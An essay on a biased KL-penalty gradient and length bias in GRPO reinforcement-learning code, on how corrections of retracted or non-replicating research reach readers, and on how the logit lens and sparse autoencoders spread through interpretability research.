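The average gradient of k3 in this example is p − r. Tang and Munos show that this is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two models swapped. (They call this the reverse KL, while Shah and colleagues call it the forward KL.) The swapped divergence is also zero only when the models agree, so k3 still pulls the policy back towards the reference model. But when a reward pulls the other way, the policy settles in a different place than it would with KL(π ‖ π_ref).

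The earlier example from DPO has a reward of 1 for response A, 0 for response B and a reference model that gives each a 50 per cent chance. With β at 1, the intended penalty produces a policy that chooses A 73 per cent of the time, while using k3 in the loss produces one that chooses it 71 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the figures are 99.995 per cent for the intended penalty and 95 per cent for k3. The k3 policy isn't the one the published objective describes, though some developers might prefer it because it keeps more variety.

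Tang and Munos regard the pull as an accident. Schulman pointed out that multiplying u − 1 by any number before adding it to k1 leaves the average value unchanged. He chose 1 because that keeps k3 from going negative. But the whole average gradient comes from this added term, so choosing 2 would double the strength of the penalty and choosing 0 would remove it.

### What the error does to real models

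Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos, working at Meta, posted their results in June 2025. They began with a toy problem of 100 possible answers, where they could calculate the true gradient. They trained a policy only to approach the reference policy. Putting k3 in the loss brought it closer, but more slowly than the correct gradient did, while putting k1 in the loss made it drift further away.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 competition maths questions, with β at 0.001. Using k3 in the loss worked about as well as using the correct gradient, reaching similar rewards at a similar distance from the reference model. They suggest that the policy never moved far enough for the difference to matter, as in the third row of the table above.

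The result changed when the two models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 reduced it only slightly.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training code usually applies the KL formula to each token separately. An odd word early in a response may lead the policy into text that is very unlikely under the reference model, but a token-by-token loss doesn't penalize the early word for what follows. Even k2 misses this effect when the code applies it token by token. This experiment also showed that including the effect made the divergence fall faster.

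In December 2025 Shah and colleagues reported full training runs that used k1 or k3 in either the loss or the reward. When the estimate is in the reward, the software subtracts it as a plain number and doesn't differentiate it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same maths questions, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator | Place | Average gradient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
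| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable, with the better test scores |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 | Loss, as in GRPO | Wrong | Stable, with weaker test scores |

Either change in GRPO would have been a mistake by itself, because switching to k3 in the reward leads to collapse and moving k1 to the loss removes the penalty. With both changes, training runs smoothly, which is presumably why DeepSeek kept them and why so few users had reason to suspect a problem.

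With β at 0.05, using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss raised Qwen's scores by an average of 6 per cent on maths tests and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's scores rose by 16 per cent and 4 per cent respectively. These gains are relative, so a 6 per cent gain would take a model that got 40 per cent of questions right to 42.4 per cent.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the correct estimator itself. Shah and colleagues used the same β for both configurations, but it may not have restrained the policy equally in each. Lower β gave better scores in their runs, so whichever configuration restrained the policy less would have had an advantage. They found that the swapped divergence stayed lower with k3 in the loss, but they say this does not directly explain the gap in performance. A penalty in the reward also penalizes early tokens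 for the divergence they lead to later, which may account for some of the gain.

The study did test one direct repair, which was to put k3 in both the reward and the loss. This restores the missing part of the gradient, and on Qwen it beat k3 in the loss alone. The study did not include k2, so it did not test the simplest repair, which is to replace k3 with k2 in the loss.

Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) compared all three estimators in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, using language models that fill in a whole text gradually instead of writing from left to right. On Sudoku puzzles, training was stable with k2, collapsed with k1 and stagnated with k3. They chose k2 partly because Tang and Munos had shown that its gradient is correct. But their code applies the formula to whole responses, where log u can be large, and k3 contains u itself. If log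 u is 20, k2 is 200 and k3 is about 485 million. The failure of k3 in their test may therefore have little to do with the bias that affects GRPO.

### Why the usual checks missed it

The code ran, the reward rose and the displayed KL estimate was accurate, because k3 estimates the value of the KL divergence well. Only the gradient was wrong, and training software doesn't normally display each loss term's gradient separately.

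A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, shows how easily users can confuse a loss's value with its gradient. People were puzzled that the loss was zero although the model was learning. One user explained that the advantages in each group add up to zero, so the reported loss is just β times the KL estimate, while the gradient is far from zero. The user took this as confirmation that the library was calculating the loss correctly. The reported value was correct, but that was no evidence that the KL term had the right gradient.

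The penalty is also often tiny. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets β at 0.001 in its recipe for reproducing DeepSeek's results. With a coefficient that small, random differences between runs could hide a gradient several times too weak or too strong. Hardly anyone tests one term of a loss separately, so few of the programmers who copied the line can have been ignoring evidence of their own, as people do in an information cascade.

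### Dividing by length

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu et al., March 2025) described another error that GRPO users inherited, this time in the main part of the loss. The original GRPO formula averages the contributions of an answer's tokens, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a push of −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token less in long wrong answers than in short ones, and rewards each token more in short right answers than in long ones.

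DeepSeek had reported that the responses of R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, kept getting longer during training. Zichen Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain some of the increase. If so, some of what researchers took as the model learning to think for longer was an effect of a division in the code.

Open code for PPO, including the OpenRLHF and verl libraries, contained the same division, although PPO's formula doesn't. Zichen Liu and colleagues were surprised to find it in every implementation they examined. The habit may come from ordinary language-model training, where programmers routinely average the loss over tokens, which does no harm when every training text has the same length. PPO's users therefore got the error from code that departed from the PPO paper, while GRPO's users could copy it from the GRPO paper.

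The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. If one answer in eight is right, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division triples the advantages, whereas if four are right, it only doubles them.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), from the same month, uses a partial fix: dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token in a group then counts equally, but tokens still count less in groups with long answers.

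Removing the length bias may not improve the model much. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO on models that search for information and found no clear gain. The paper leaves open why the division matters so little. The comparison covers only one kind of task, but like the stable runs with k3, it suggests that a model can learn well from a gradient that is wrong on average, if the gradient points in roughly the right direction.

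### Dropping the KL term

Many developers had stopped using the KL penalty before anyone corrected it. DAPO, an influential variant of GRPO from March 2025, omits the penalty. The reasons, according to Shah and colleagues, are that the model can explore more and that training uses less memory, because the reference model doesn't have to stay loaded. Hugging Face now sets β to 0 by default in TRL's GRPO trainer and says that omitting the term has become common practice. Prime-RL, another library, seems to have removed its KL loss entirely.

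Leaving out the penalty is a reasonable response to the dispute, at least for maths and code. Tang and Munos took no position on whether the penalty is necessary and asked only what happens if a developer wants it. In Shah and colleagues' test on a code-reasoning task, training without a penalty gave the best results.

However, the same study includes a case where the penalty helped. In large training runs, some machines generate answers while others update the policy, so the answers come from a version that is several updates old. With delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates, training Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

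These experiments all used rewards from a program that checks the answer. In RLHF, the KL penalty also helps keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so success without the penalty in maths is weak evidence that alignment researchers, for whom the correct gradient probably matters most, can drop it too.

### How far the correction has spread

Several groups noticed the problem with k3 at almost the same time, about five years after Schulman's post and 15 months after *DeepSeekMath*. In May 2025 Yifan Zhang and colleagues showed in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that k3 corresponds to a generalised KL divergence, which also covers quantities that don't add up to 1. In June *KDRL*, a paper on combining imitation with reinforcement learning, derived that k3 has a biased gradient and k2 an unbiased one. Tang and Munos posted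 their note the same month.

Tang and Munos consider k3 in the loss a bug, and they describe earlier work by Yifan Zhang's group as treating it as a design choice. For a single choice between answers, a developer could defend it as a design choice, because the result is exactly the swapped divergence. The defence is weaker for text, because the swapped divergence requires responses from the reference model and the code uses responses from the policy. According to Tang and Munos, the result is not the gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses. *DeepSeekMath* also states the unswapped divergence as its target, so it seems fairer to call it a bug.

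Explanations for practitioners were slower to change. On 2 July 2025 Yihua Zhang published *Re-understanding KL Approximation from an RL-for-LLM Lens*, a careful reading of Schulman's post for people who train language models. He questions Schulman's explanation of why k1 is so noisy and recommends k2 or k3 because, he argues, their lower variance makes gradients steadier. He doesn't mention that k2 and k3 have different gradients on average.

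His step-by-step recipe also inverts the ratio u, although a later passage gives it correctly. In the two-answer example with p at 0.5 and r at 0.999, the inverted k3 averages about 246 instead of 2.76. A programmer who tried this would probably notice such an absurd number, but the gradient error has no such visible sign.

By the end of October Jian Hu, OpenRLHF's lead author, had written a post analyzing the gradients of the three estimators and which one suits the KL loss (Hu (2025)). DeepSeek changed its method soon afterwards. According to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a blogger's notes on the company's December model, its researchers now multiply k3 by an importance ratio, the policy's current probability for a token divided by its probability when the token was sampled. If the policy hasn't changed since sampling, the ratio is exactly 1 and k3 keeps the same value. But the software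 still differentiates the ratio, which supplies the missing part of the gradient.

Researchers continued to publish versions of this fix in 2026. In January, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) introduced "k3+", which reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. In February, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) introduced "K3++", which multiplies k3 by a ratio, much as DeepSeek does. When the samples come from the current policy, both have the same gradient as k2 for every sample. Schulman's 2020 post had started with k2, a trick he had used himself, and then recommended k3 as an improvement. The new versions have the advantage that the reported value remains unbiased. In June, *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) warned that common implementations of GRPO apply the KL term in a biased way, and derived the correction again.

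Several libraries already let users choose the correct method. Shah and colleagues list the one or two settings that put k1 in the reward in each of verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, but users have to know about the problem to look for them. TRL's manual page still gives k3 as the KL estimate, so the default β of 0 avoids the error mainly by switching the penalty off. Anyone who sets β above 0 and follows the documented loss will bring back the biased gradient.

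*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) collects such problems in one place. It has a chapter on the "hidden length bias" and lists KL estimators among the traps in its catalogue of failures. Verma complains that the knowledge he needed was scattered across a dozen papers, none of which told him what to do when a run was failing.

TRL has corrected the length bias more completely than the literature has. Hugging Face no longer divides by each answer's length in the loss it documents, and cites Zichen Liu and colleagues as the reason. But *AgentMath* (December 2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (May 2026) both leave out the KL penalty and keep the division, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) gives GRPO with both. Researchers often copy a formula into a paper's background section and run a library's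 newer code, so these papers don't prove that anyone trained a model with the old loss. But anyone who writes new code from their equations will put the division back.

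## When a widely shared result is refuted, does the correction catch up?

Researchers took about 15 months to point out the biased gradient in GRPO's KL term, and nobody has counted how often such corrections reach the people who copied the error. Other fields have better records, including journal retractions and hundreds of published studies that psychologists and economists have repeated to see whether the results hold. In these fields, a correction tends to arrive after most people have stopped talking about a paper but while researchers are still citing it.

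### Attention fades before the retraction

Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, compared 3,851 retracted papers with 19,255 unretracted ones. They matched each retracted paper with five from the same journal, published within two years of it, with a similar number of authors and a similarly cited leading author. In the six months after publication, the papers later retracted received more mentions than their matches on social media, in the news, on blogs and on reference sites such as Wikipedia. The gap was proportionally larger in the news and on reference sites than on social media and blogs, so editors at those outlets did not keep flawed papers out.

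By the time journals retracted the papers, hardly anyone was discussing the findings. In the two months before retraction, 80.2 per cent of the papers received no mentions, and in the final month 93.6 per cent received none. Retraction prompted new posts, but these were mostly about the retraction itself. When Peng and colleagues excluded posts about the retraction, the retracted papers drew no more mentions than the matched papers, and interest declined no faster than before.

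The researchers conclude that retraction is not an effective way to reduce online attention. That is fair for slow retractions, because the papers are getting little attention by then. For papers that took more than seven months to retract, the last month before retraction accounted for a very small share of mentions. A quicker retraction might reduce attention more.

### Readers who notice first

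Some readers express doubts about a paper long before a journal retracts it. Peng and colleagues searched 42,766 tweets for words such as "wonder", "concern" and "suspect", and annotators read the 7,036 that contained such a word. According to Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022), the average share of critical tweets was more than twice as high for papers that journals later retracted as for the others.

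Critical tweets were rare in both groups, though. The three annotators agreed that 720 tweets were critical and disagreed about another 835. Even if every disputed tweet was critical, and the word list missed a tenth of the criticism, only about 4 per cent of the tweets would have expressed any doubt. The definition of a critical tweet also included confusion and disbelief, and nobody checked whether the critics had found the real flaw.

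Public attention may also make journals retract papers sooner. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, studied 15,461 papers that were retracted after two and a half years on average. Papers with a lot of news coverage or many posts on X before retraction were retracted sooner than unmentioned papers from the same field with similar dates, journals and authors. Blog coverage showed no significant effect. Papers that take longer to be retracted have more time to collect mentions, which should make the much-discussed papers look slower, so the result is stronger than it seems.

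However, the matching did not account for the reason for retraction. Mistakes accounted for 60.9 per cent of retractions in the group with heavy news coverage and 32.0 per cent in its comparison group. Journals took an average of 783 days to retract a paper for a mistake, compared with 1,142 for falsification and 1,291 for self-plagiarism. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the difference in reasons alone would lead journals to retract the heavily covered papers about 100 days sooner.

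Zheng and colleagues also report that early news coverage was negative for 89 per cent of the heavily covered papers, and take this as a sign that journalists were discussing the flaws. But their software looks words up in a dictionary of emotional terms, so it might classify a neutral story about a deadly virus as negative.

### Faster corrections for preprints

Preprint servers seem to correct the record faster than journals. *Comparative analysis of retracted pre-print and peer-reviewed articles on COVID-19* (Sra, Arora and colleagues, 2022) found a median time to retraction of 29 days for 40 preprints and 139 days for 143 journal articles. The HIV-inserts preprint was withdrawn even faster, within two or three days.

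A difference of 110 days matters a great deal if interest fades fast. If interest in a paper halves every month, a correction after 29 days comes too late for about half of the paper's readers, and one after 139 days comes too late for 96 per cent.

Sra and colleagues conclude that preprints lead to errors being found faster, but the preprints and journal articles they compared probably contained different errors. Referees had presumably removed some obvious mistakes from the journal articles, and those that remained would take longer to find. Online attention was not related to the speed of retraction in either group, which seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues. But this sample was small, and its attention scores included reactions to the retraction itself.

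### Citations after a retraction

Researchers cite papers for years, so even a late retraction can change how often a paper is cited. In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2022) report two earlier estimates that retracted biomedical papers received 65 and 69 per cent fewer citations a year than similar unretracted papers. Papers on related subjects also lost 5 to 10 per cent of their citations.

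The citations that remain rarely mention the problem. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited a biomedical paper after the year of its retraction. Only 5.4 per cent acknowledged the retraction. An author who cites a paper in three sentences may mention its retraction in only one, so more than 5.4 per cent of authors probably knew, but nowhere near all of them could have.

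Authors are much more likely to acknowledge notorious retractions. Hsiao and Schneider list an earlier study in which 95 of 200 citations of two retracted COVID-19 papers acknowledged the retraction. For Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, the share rose from 38 per cent in 2005–2010 to 72 per cent in 2011–2018, after a full retraction and years of publicity. The *Lancet* had retracted part of the paper in 2004 and the rest in 2010.

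Corrections fared worse for other COVID-19 papers. Thomasy's *Gone but Not Forgotten* describes a study in which retracted clinical papers had gathered more than 1,000 citations, largely uncritical. Many of the citing authors had submitted their manuscripts after the retraction.

The most quoted figure about the pandemic's retracted papers, 593 citations, is the highest count among the 140 retracted COVID-19 publications that Syed, Syed and colleagues (2023) examined. Bagchi and colleagues repeat it as evidence that preprints spread misinformation, but the median in Sra and colleagues' data was three citations, for both preprints and journal articles. Syed and colleagues find it reassuring that they couldn't retrieve a preprint for 132 of the 140 publications, but some of those publications may never have had one.

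News coverage after a retraction may even increase citations of the retracted paper. Zheng and colleagues compared papers with at least four news mentions after retraction with retracted papers that had none. In their model, yearly citations of the covered papers rose by about 90 per cent relative to those of the others. Some of the new citations were probably warnings, which the study did not separate from endorsements. Journalists may also have covered these retractions because researchers were still interested in the work.

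A young paper's citations can rise after its retraction and still be far below what they would have been otherwise. Such a rise is consistent with the estimates of a 65 to 69 per cent loss in citations, which come from comparisons with unretracted papers.

### A retracted paper in *Nature*

An error can also spread through papers that never cite its source. In December 2012, *Nature* published a paper by Narayan and colleagues reporting that blocking a protein called sirtuin-2 prevents one kind of cell death. The journal published a retraction in February 2014, after several groups failed to reproduce the result. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* (van der Vet and Nijveen, 2016) traced every paper that led back to the retracted paper through any chain of citations. By March 2015 there were 1,626, of which 57 cited it directly.

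Nearly all of the 57 papers simply repeated the finding, and 27 of the 28 review articles among them stated it as fact. Only two of the 57 showed any awareness of the doubts or the retraction, which Hsiao and Schneider record as 3.5 per cent. That figure is unfairly low, because 37 of the papers were already in the database about two weeks after the retraction. Two out of the remaining 20 is 10 per cent, and some of those 20 were probably finished before the retraction too.

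van der Vet and Nijveen then looked for the error further down the chains. They searched the indirectly citing papers for any that dealt with both sirtuins and this kind of cell death, found ten and read them all. None passed on the retracted result. The likely reason is that the paper was famous, so anyone who wanted to use its finding cited it directly.

Hsiao and Schneider describe a different case, in which the error did spread. Researchers followed 161 citations of papers that had described a retracted study's methods or results. In 23 of them, the citing paper relied on the retracted information without citing its source. Van der Vet and Nijveen suspect that this happens more with obscure papers, whose results spread slowly but can lose the link to their source. Code copied from a library or tutorial can also lose that link.

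Two later papers, by groups unconnected to the original team or its critics, suggest that Narayan and colleagues' result may have been right after all.

### Findings that fail to replicate

When other researchers repeat a study and don't get the same result, the original paper usually stays in the journal without any notice. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science that three large projects had tried to replicate. They counted a replication as successful if it found an effect in the same direction with a p-value of 0.05 or less. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were really no effect.)

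The papers that failed to replicate had gathered an average of 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than the ones that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the replication results came out. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that 12 per cent of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure.

Before the replications, experts bet on which papers would fail, and they predicted the outcomes well. The papers they trusted least were also cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that referees and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though they say their data can't establish a cause.

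The claim became garbled as it spread. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post that borrows the paper's title, quotes the first sentence of the press release, which says that nonreplicable papers "are cited 153 times more". The paper found that they had 153 more citations, not 153 times as many. If a replicable paper had 100 citations, its nonreplicable counterpart would have 253 according to the paper, but more than 15,000 according to the press release. The wording of the original article makes this misreading easy, since it says that the papers "are cited almost 16 times more per year".

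Carol Ting, whose message prompted the post, objects to using a single threshold to sort papers into replicable and nonreplicable. A replication with a p-value of 0.06 hardly shows that the original finding was false. Her objection has some force, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also compared citations with the size of the replicated effect, which avoids the threshold, and found a weaker relationship (p = 0.057).

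One commenter on the post wondered whether replicators choose famous studies that they expect to fail, which would create the pattern artificially. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had anticipated this, and used these three projects because each selected its papers by objective criteria. Another commenter pointed out that surprising results are more likely both to be flukes and to attract citations. This would explain the gap without any lapse by referees, and seems at least as plausible.

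Whether a failed replication reduces a paper's citations is a separate question. Several groups have tried to answer it with different comparisons.

| Study | Original papers | Comparison | Change after a failed replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 in three fields | Papers that replicated | No significant change in the gap |
| von Hippel | 98 in psychology | Papers that replicated | 5 to 9% fewer citations, not significant |
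| Clark and colleagues | 228 in psychology | The same papers' earlier trend | 14% fewer citations |
| Coupé and Reed | 204 in economics | Unreplicated papers with similar citation histories | No evidence of a fall |

The most encouraging result comes from *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023). They studied only papers that had failed to replicate, and estimated how many citations each would have received if its earlier trend had continued. Average citations fell from 24.1 to 20.8 a year, and the shortfall grew with time. But a failed replication often comes when a whole line of research is losing credibility, and Clark and colleagues accept that other criticism may have caused some of the decline.

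Coupé and Reed matched papers on their citations in each year before the replication. For a paper cited 2, 5 and 8 times in three successive years, a paper cited 2, 6 and 7 times is a better match than one cited 1, 4 and 10 times, although all three have the same total. This controls well for a paper's popularity before the replication, but many of the 204 papers had no close match, and the main samples contained only 74 to 142 of them.

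The psychology results are not fully independent, because von Hippel's *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022) and Schafmeister's *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (2021) both rely on the same large project, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy use some of its papers too. Schafmeister found little evidence of any adjustment in citations, and von Hippel found that fewer than 3 per cent of the articles citing an original study also cited the replication attempt.

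A failed replication therefore seems to reduce a paper's citations by at most a seventh, and perhaps not at all, while a retraction reduces them by about two-thirds. The official notice probably explains part of the difference. But journals retract papers only for serious faults, often including fraud, whereas a failed replication may leave doubt about which study was right. Machine-learning researchers mostly correct one another in new preprints and posts, which are much more like failed replications than retractions.

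### Errors that nobody catches

All these retraction studies start from errors that somebody found. Peng and colleagues note that attention brings scrutiny, so flawed papers may seem unusually popular partly because fewer people examine the unpopular ones. Suppose there are 1,000 flawed papers, of which 100 are famous, and that readers catch half of the famous errors and 2 per cent of the others. Journals would then retract 50 famous papers and 18 obscure ones. Nearly three-quarters of the retracted papers would be famous, compared with a tenth of all the flawed papers.

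Estimates of how quickly errors are corrected have a similar problem. Sra and colleagues searched for retractions up to March 2022 among papers published since January 2020, so their data could not include an error that took three years to find. The true delays are longer than the medians suggest, and the medians also leave out errors that nobody ever finds.

The same problem may make informal critics look better than they are. People remember a blogger who exposes a real mistake, but a blogger whose mistaken criticism puts people off a sound method may never find out, and no database records the users that method lost. Informal readers sometimes catch errors within days, but we don't know what share of errors they catch or how often their criticisms are wrong.

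Replication projects partly avoid this problem because they test papers that nobody had reason to suspect. In the three projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used, 39 per cent of the psychology experiments, 61 per cent of 18 economics studies and 62 per cent of 21 papers from *Nature* and *Science* replicated. Journals retract roughly one paper in 10,000, according to van der Vet and Nijveen. A failed replication doesn't prove an error, but the difference suggests that journals retract only a small share of unreliable papers.

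Alignment researchers could do something similar by drawing 50 preprints at random from one year and rerunning the main experiment in each. Random selection matters more than the number of preprints, because choosing papers that people already doubt would bring back the original problem.

### Which remedies help?

Making retractions more visible is the obvious first step, since many authors who cite retracted papers probably don't know about the notice. *Nature* printed "RETRACTED" in red on every digital page of the sirtuin paper. But when van der Vet and Nijveen searched Google Scholar a year later, the paper came up first without a warning, and the retraction notice was on the second page of results. Researchers also keep copies they downloaded before the retraction. All 40 retracted preprints that Sra and colleagues studied carried a notice on the server, and 31 were still available in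 full.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that publishers and reference-management software should check every reference list against the database kept by Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions. Authors would then learn of a retraction while they can still change the text. Zheng and colleagues report no trial of the idea, and it would not catch failed replications or criticism on blogs, because these don't produce retraction notices. Von Hippel proposes that journals should require authors to cite replications alongside the original findings, which would help with failed replications.

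Authors on arXiv can correct a preprint by posting a revised version, and they don't seem to lose citations by doing so. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that revised computer-science papers gain 18.4 citations over five years, give or take 17.6, and physics papers 4.3, give or take 0.9. The first estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, and authors may take more trouble over their better papers. The study also doesn't separate corrections of errors from new experiments or tidier wording. A revision doesn't update the explanations people have already written. The current version of the DPO paper dates from 2024, for example, so a tutorial from the summer of 2023 describes an earlier text.

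Another approach is to review the explanations themselves. *Distill* did this for its articles until it paused in 2021, when its volunteer editors were burned out. The machine-learning conference ICLR has a track for reviewed blog posts. Unlike an ordinary post, a reviewed one has a second person responsible for checking its derivations. But review takes a lot of scarce expert time, and nobody seems to have measured whether reviewed posts contain fewer errors or whether their corrections reach more people.

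Public criticism has somewhat better support, because Zheng and colleagues found shorter delays for papers with many posts on X. Their study covered only papers that journals eventually retracted, so it can't show how often public criticism leads to no action.

Unlike the other fields, machine learning can spread a correction through software libraries. When a library's maintainers fix a formula, everyone who installs the new version gets the correction, including people who never knew about the mistake. Hugging Face did this for GRPO's length bias. A citation study would not detect this, because users may go on citing the original paper as before. The fix doesn't reach anyone who pinned an old version of the library or pasted the faulty line into their own code.

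## Do explainers steer which problems alignment researchers choose?

Explainers may influence which problems researchers choose by drawing attention to some work over other work. Their tutorials also train newcomers, who will probably start with the methods they have practised, and their lists of open problems supply students with projects. With the tools that explainers release or document, some experiments take a day, while others still take months. This influence matters because correcting a library doesn't recover the years that researchers spent on the wrong problem.

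Interpretability is a good place to look for these influences. Its researchers study what happens inside a model, often hoping to find dangers that its answers don't reveal. Much of their work first appears on websites and forums. They adopted one method, the sparse autoencoder, very quickly, and many lost enthusiasm for it almost as fast.

### A forum post becomes a standard tool

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced an earlier tool, the "logit lens", in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The tool shows how a language model's prediction develops from layer to layer.

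A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. In the largest version of GPT-2 the list has 1,600 numbers and there are 48 layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix, W_U. This gives a score, or logit, for each of 50,257 possible next tokens, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. nostalgebraist applied this last step to the lists from earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there:

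LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W_U.

Here h is the list at the chosen layer, and LayerNorm rescales it as the model would. The results often made sense. When the text ended in "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess at one stage was "oreceptor", and in later layers it changed to the correct "oregressive".

The logit lens needs no training, and the post linked to a notebook that readers could run. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) list four papers from 2022 and 2023 that adopted the method in the strict sense, by using it. More than 60 later forum posts and comments link to the post, including two versions of a reading list by Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and one person's application to a training programme. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, teaches the method in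 an online course and credits it to an "anonymous blog post".

nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of the information in a model, but also drew a broad conclusion from one family of models. In GPT-2, the middle layers seemed almost never to resemble the input, which suggested that the model converts each word into a prediction at once. Two commenters proposed comparing the layers with the input as well as the output. The new plots showed that GPT-2 preserved some tokens well, such as a first mention of "plasma" that it would later have to copy. nostalgebraist added the plots to the post and thanked both commenters.

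### What the tuned lens repaired

By May 2021 nostalgebraist had also tried the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models. According to Belrose and colleagues, it worked badly, and a modified version helped only partly. They found similar failures in two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of these models, the lens's top prediction was often the input token itself, the opposite of what the original post had reported for GPT-2.

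Even when the lens's guesses looked sensible, it gave some words too much probability and others too little. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities for each word over a large body of text and compared them with the model's final probabilities. For most layers of one GPT-Neo model, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives a word about a sixteenth of the probability that the model finally gives it. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family was only 0.0068 bits.

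Part of the trouble is that layers can store the same information in different forms. Suppose a tiny model uses two numbers, the first for "cat" and the second for "dog". Leaving out the rescaling, a final list of (2, 1) gives "cat" a probability of 73 per cent. If an earlier layer keeps the two numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 2), the logit lens gives "dog" 73 per cent instead. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer:

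TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A · h + b).

In the example, the matrix A would swap the two numbers. The list of constants b stands in for what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to make the lens's output match the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens on every model family they tested, and had much less bias.

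A thorough repair took two and a half years, which is a long time for a known fault, although nostalgebraist had reported the main failure within one year. People were still linking to the original post in July 2026, but a link doesn't show which lens they used. Belrose and colleagues seem to have taken a question as well as a tool from the post, since they also studied how a prediction forms across layers. They might have arrived at that question without the post, because other researchers had already described networks as refining a guess step by step.

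### How a sparse autoencoder works

The logit lens translates a model's activations into next-word predictions, but an activation may hold concepts that are not about the next word. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

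Suppose a model uses two neurons to represent three concepts, whose directions point 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). Measuring how far this points along each direction gives 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for the other two. Setting negative values to zero leaves the right answer. When the first two concepts are present together, the same procedure gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. So overlapping directions work well only when few concepts are active at once.

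A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without being told what the concepts are. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe its two halves. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. A decoder then adds up one direction for each active entry to produce a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active entries in z).

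The first term penalises lost information and the second penalises using many features at once. With a larger λ, fewer features are active and people usually find them easier to interpret, but the reconstruction gets worse. Neither term requires the features to match concepts that the model uses, and different sets of features can have the same loss.

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They can also "steer" the model by fixing a feature at a high value and passing the altered activation to the remaining layers.

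### From course notes to the centre of a field

Sparse autoencoders were not a new idea. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts (2026) traces them to course notes from 2011 and points to their use on word representations in 2017. Potts, a Stanford professor who works on rival methods, tells this history in notes to a comic song he wrote about the field.

Potts also thinks a summary helped to connect interpretability with AI safety. In 2019 Evan Hubinger wrote a LessWrong post that set out Chris Olah's reasons for thinking interpretability could help catch misaligned models. Potts calls it "clearly a key link" in making the forum a centre for interpretability research. If he is right, Hubinger's explanation of Olah's views influenced what a community worked on, but Potts offers no data on how many readers changed their research.

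LessWrong's page on sparse autoencoders dates several of the next steps. The table adds some from other sources.

| Date | What appeared | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | A forum report on using sparse autoencoders to undo superposition | Attention |
| Winter 2022–23 | Nanda's 200 open problems | Projects |
| October 2023 | Anthropic's web paper *Towards Monosemanticity* | Attention |
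| November 2023 | Callum McDougall's exercises with runnable code | Training |
| February 2024 | Joseph Bloom's free autoencoders for GPT-2 | Tools |
| May 2024 | Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude" | Attention |
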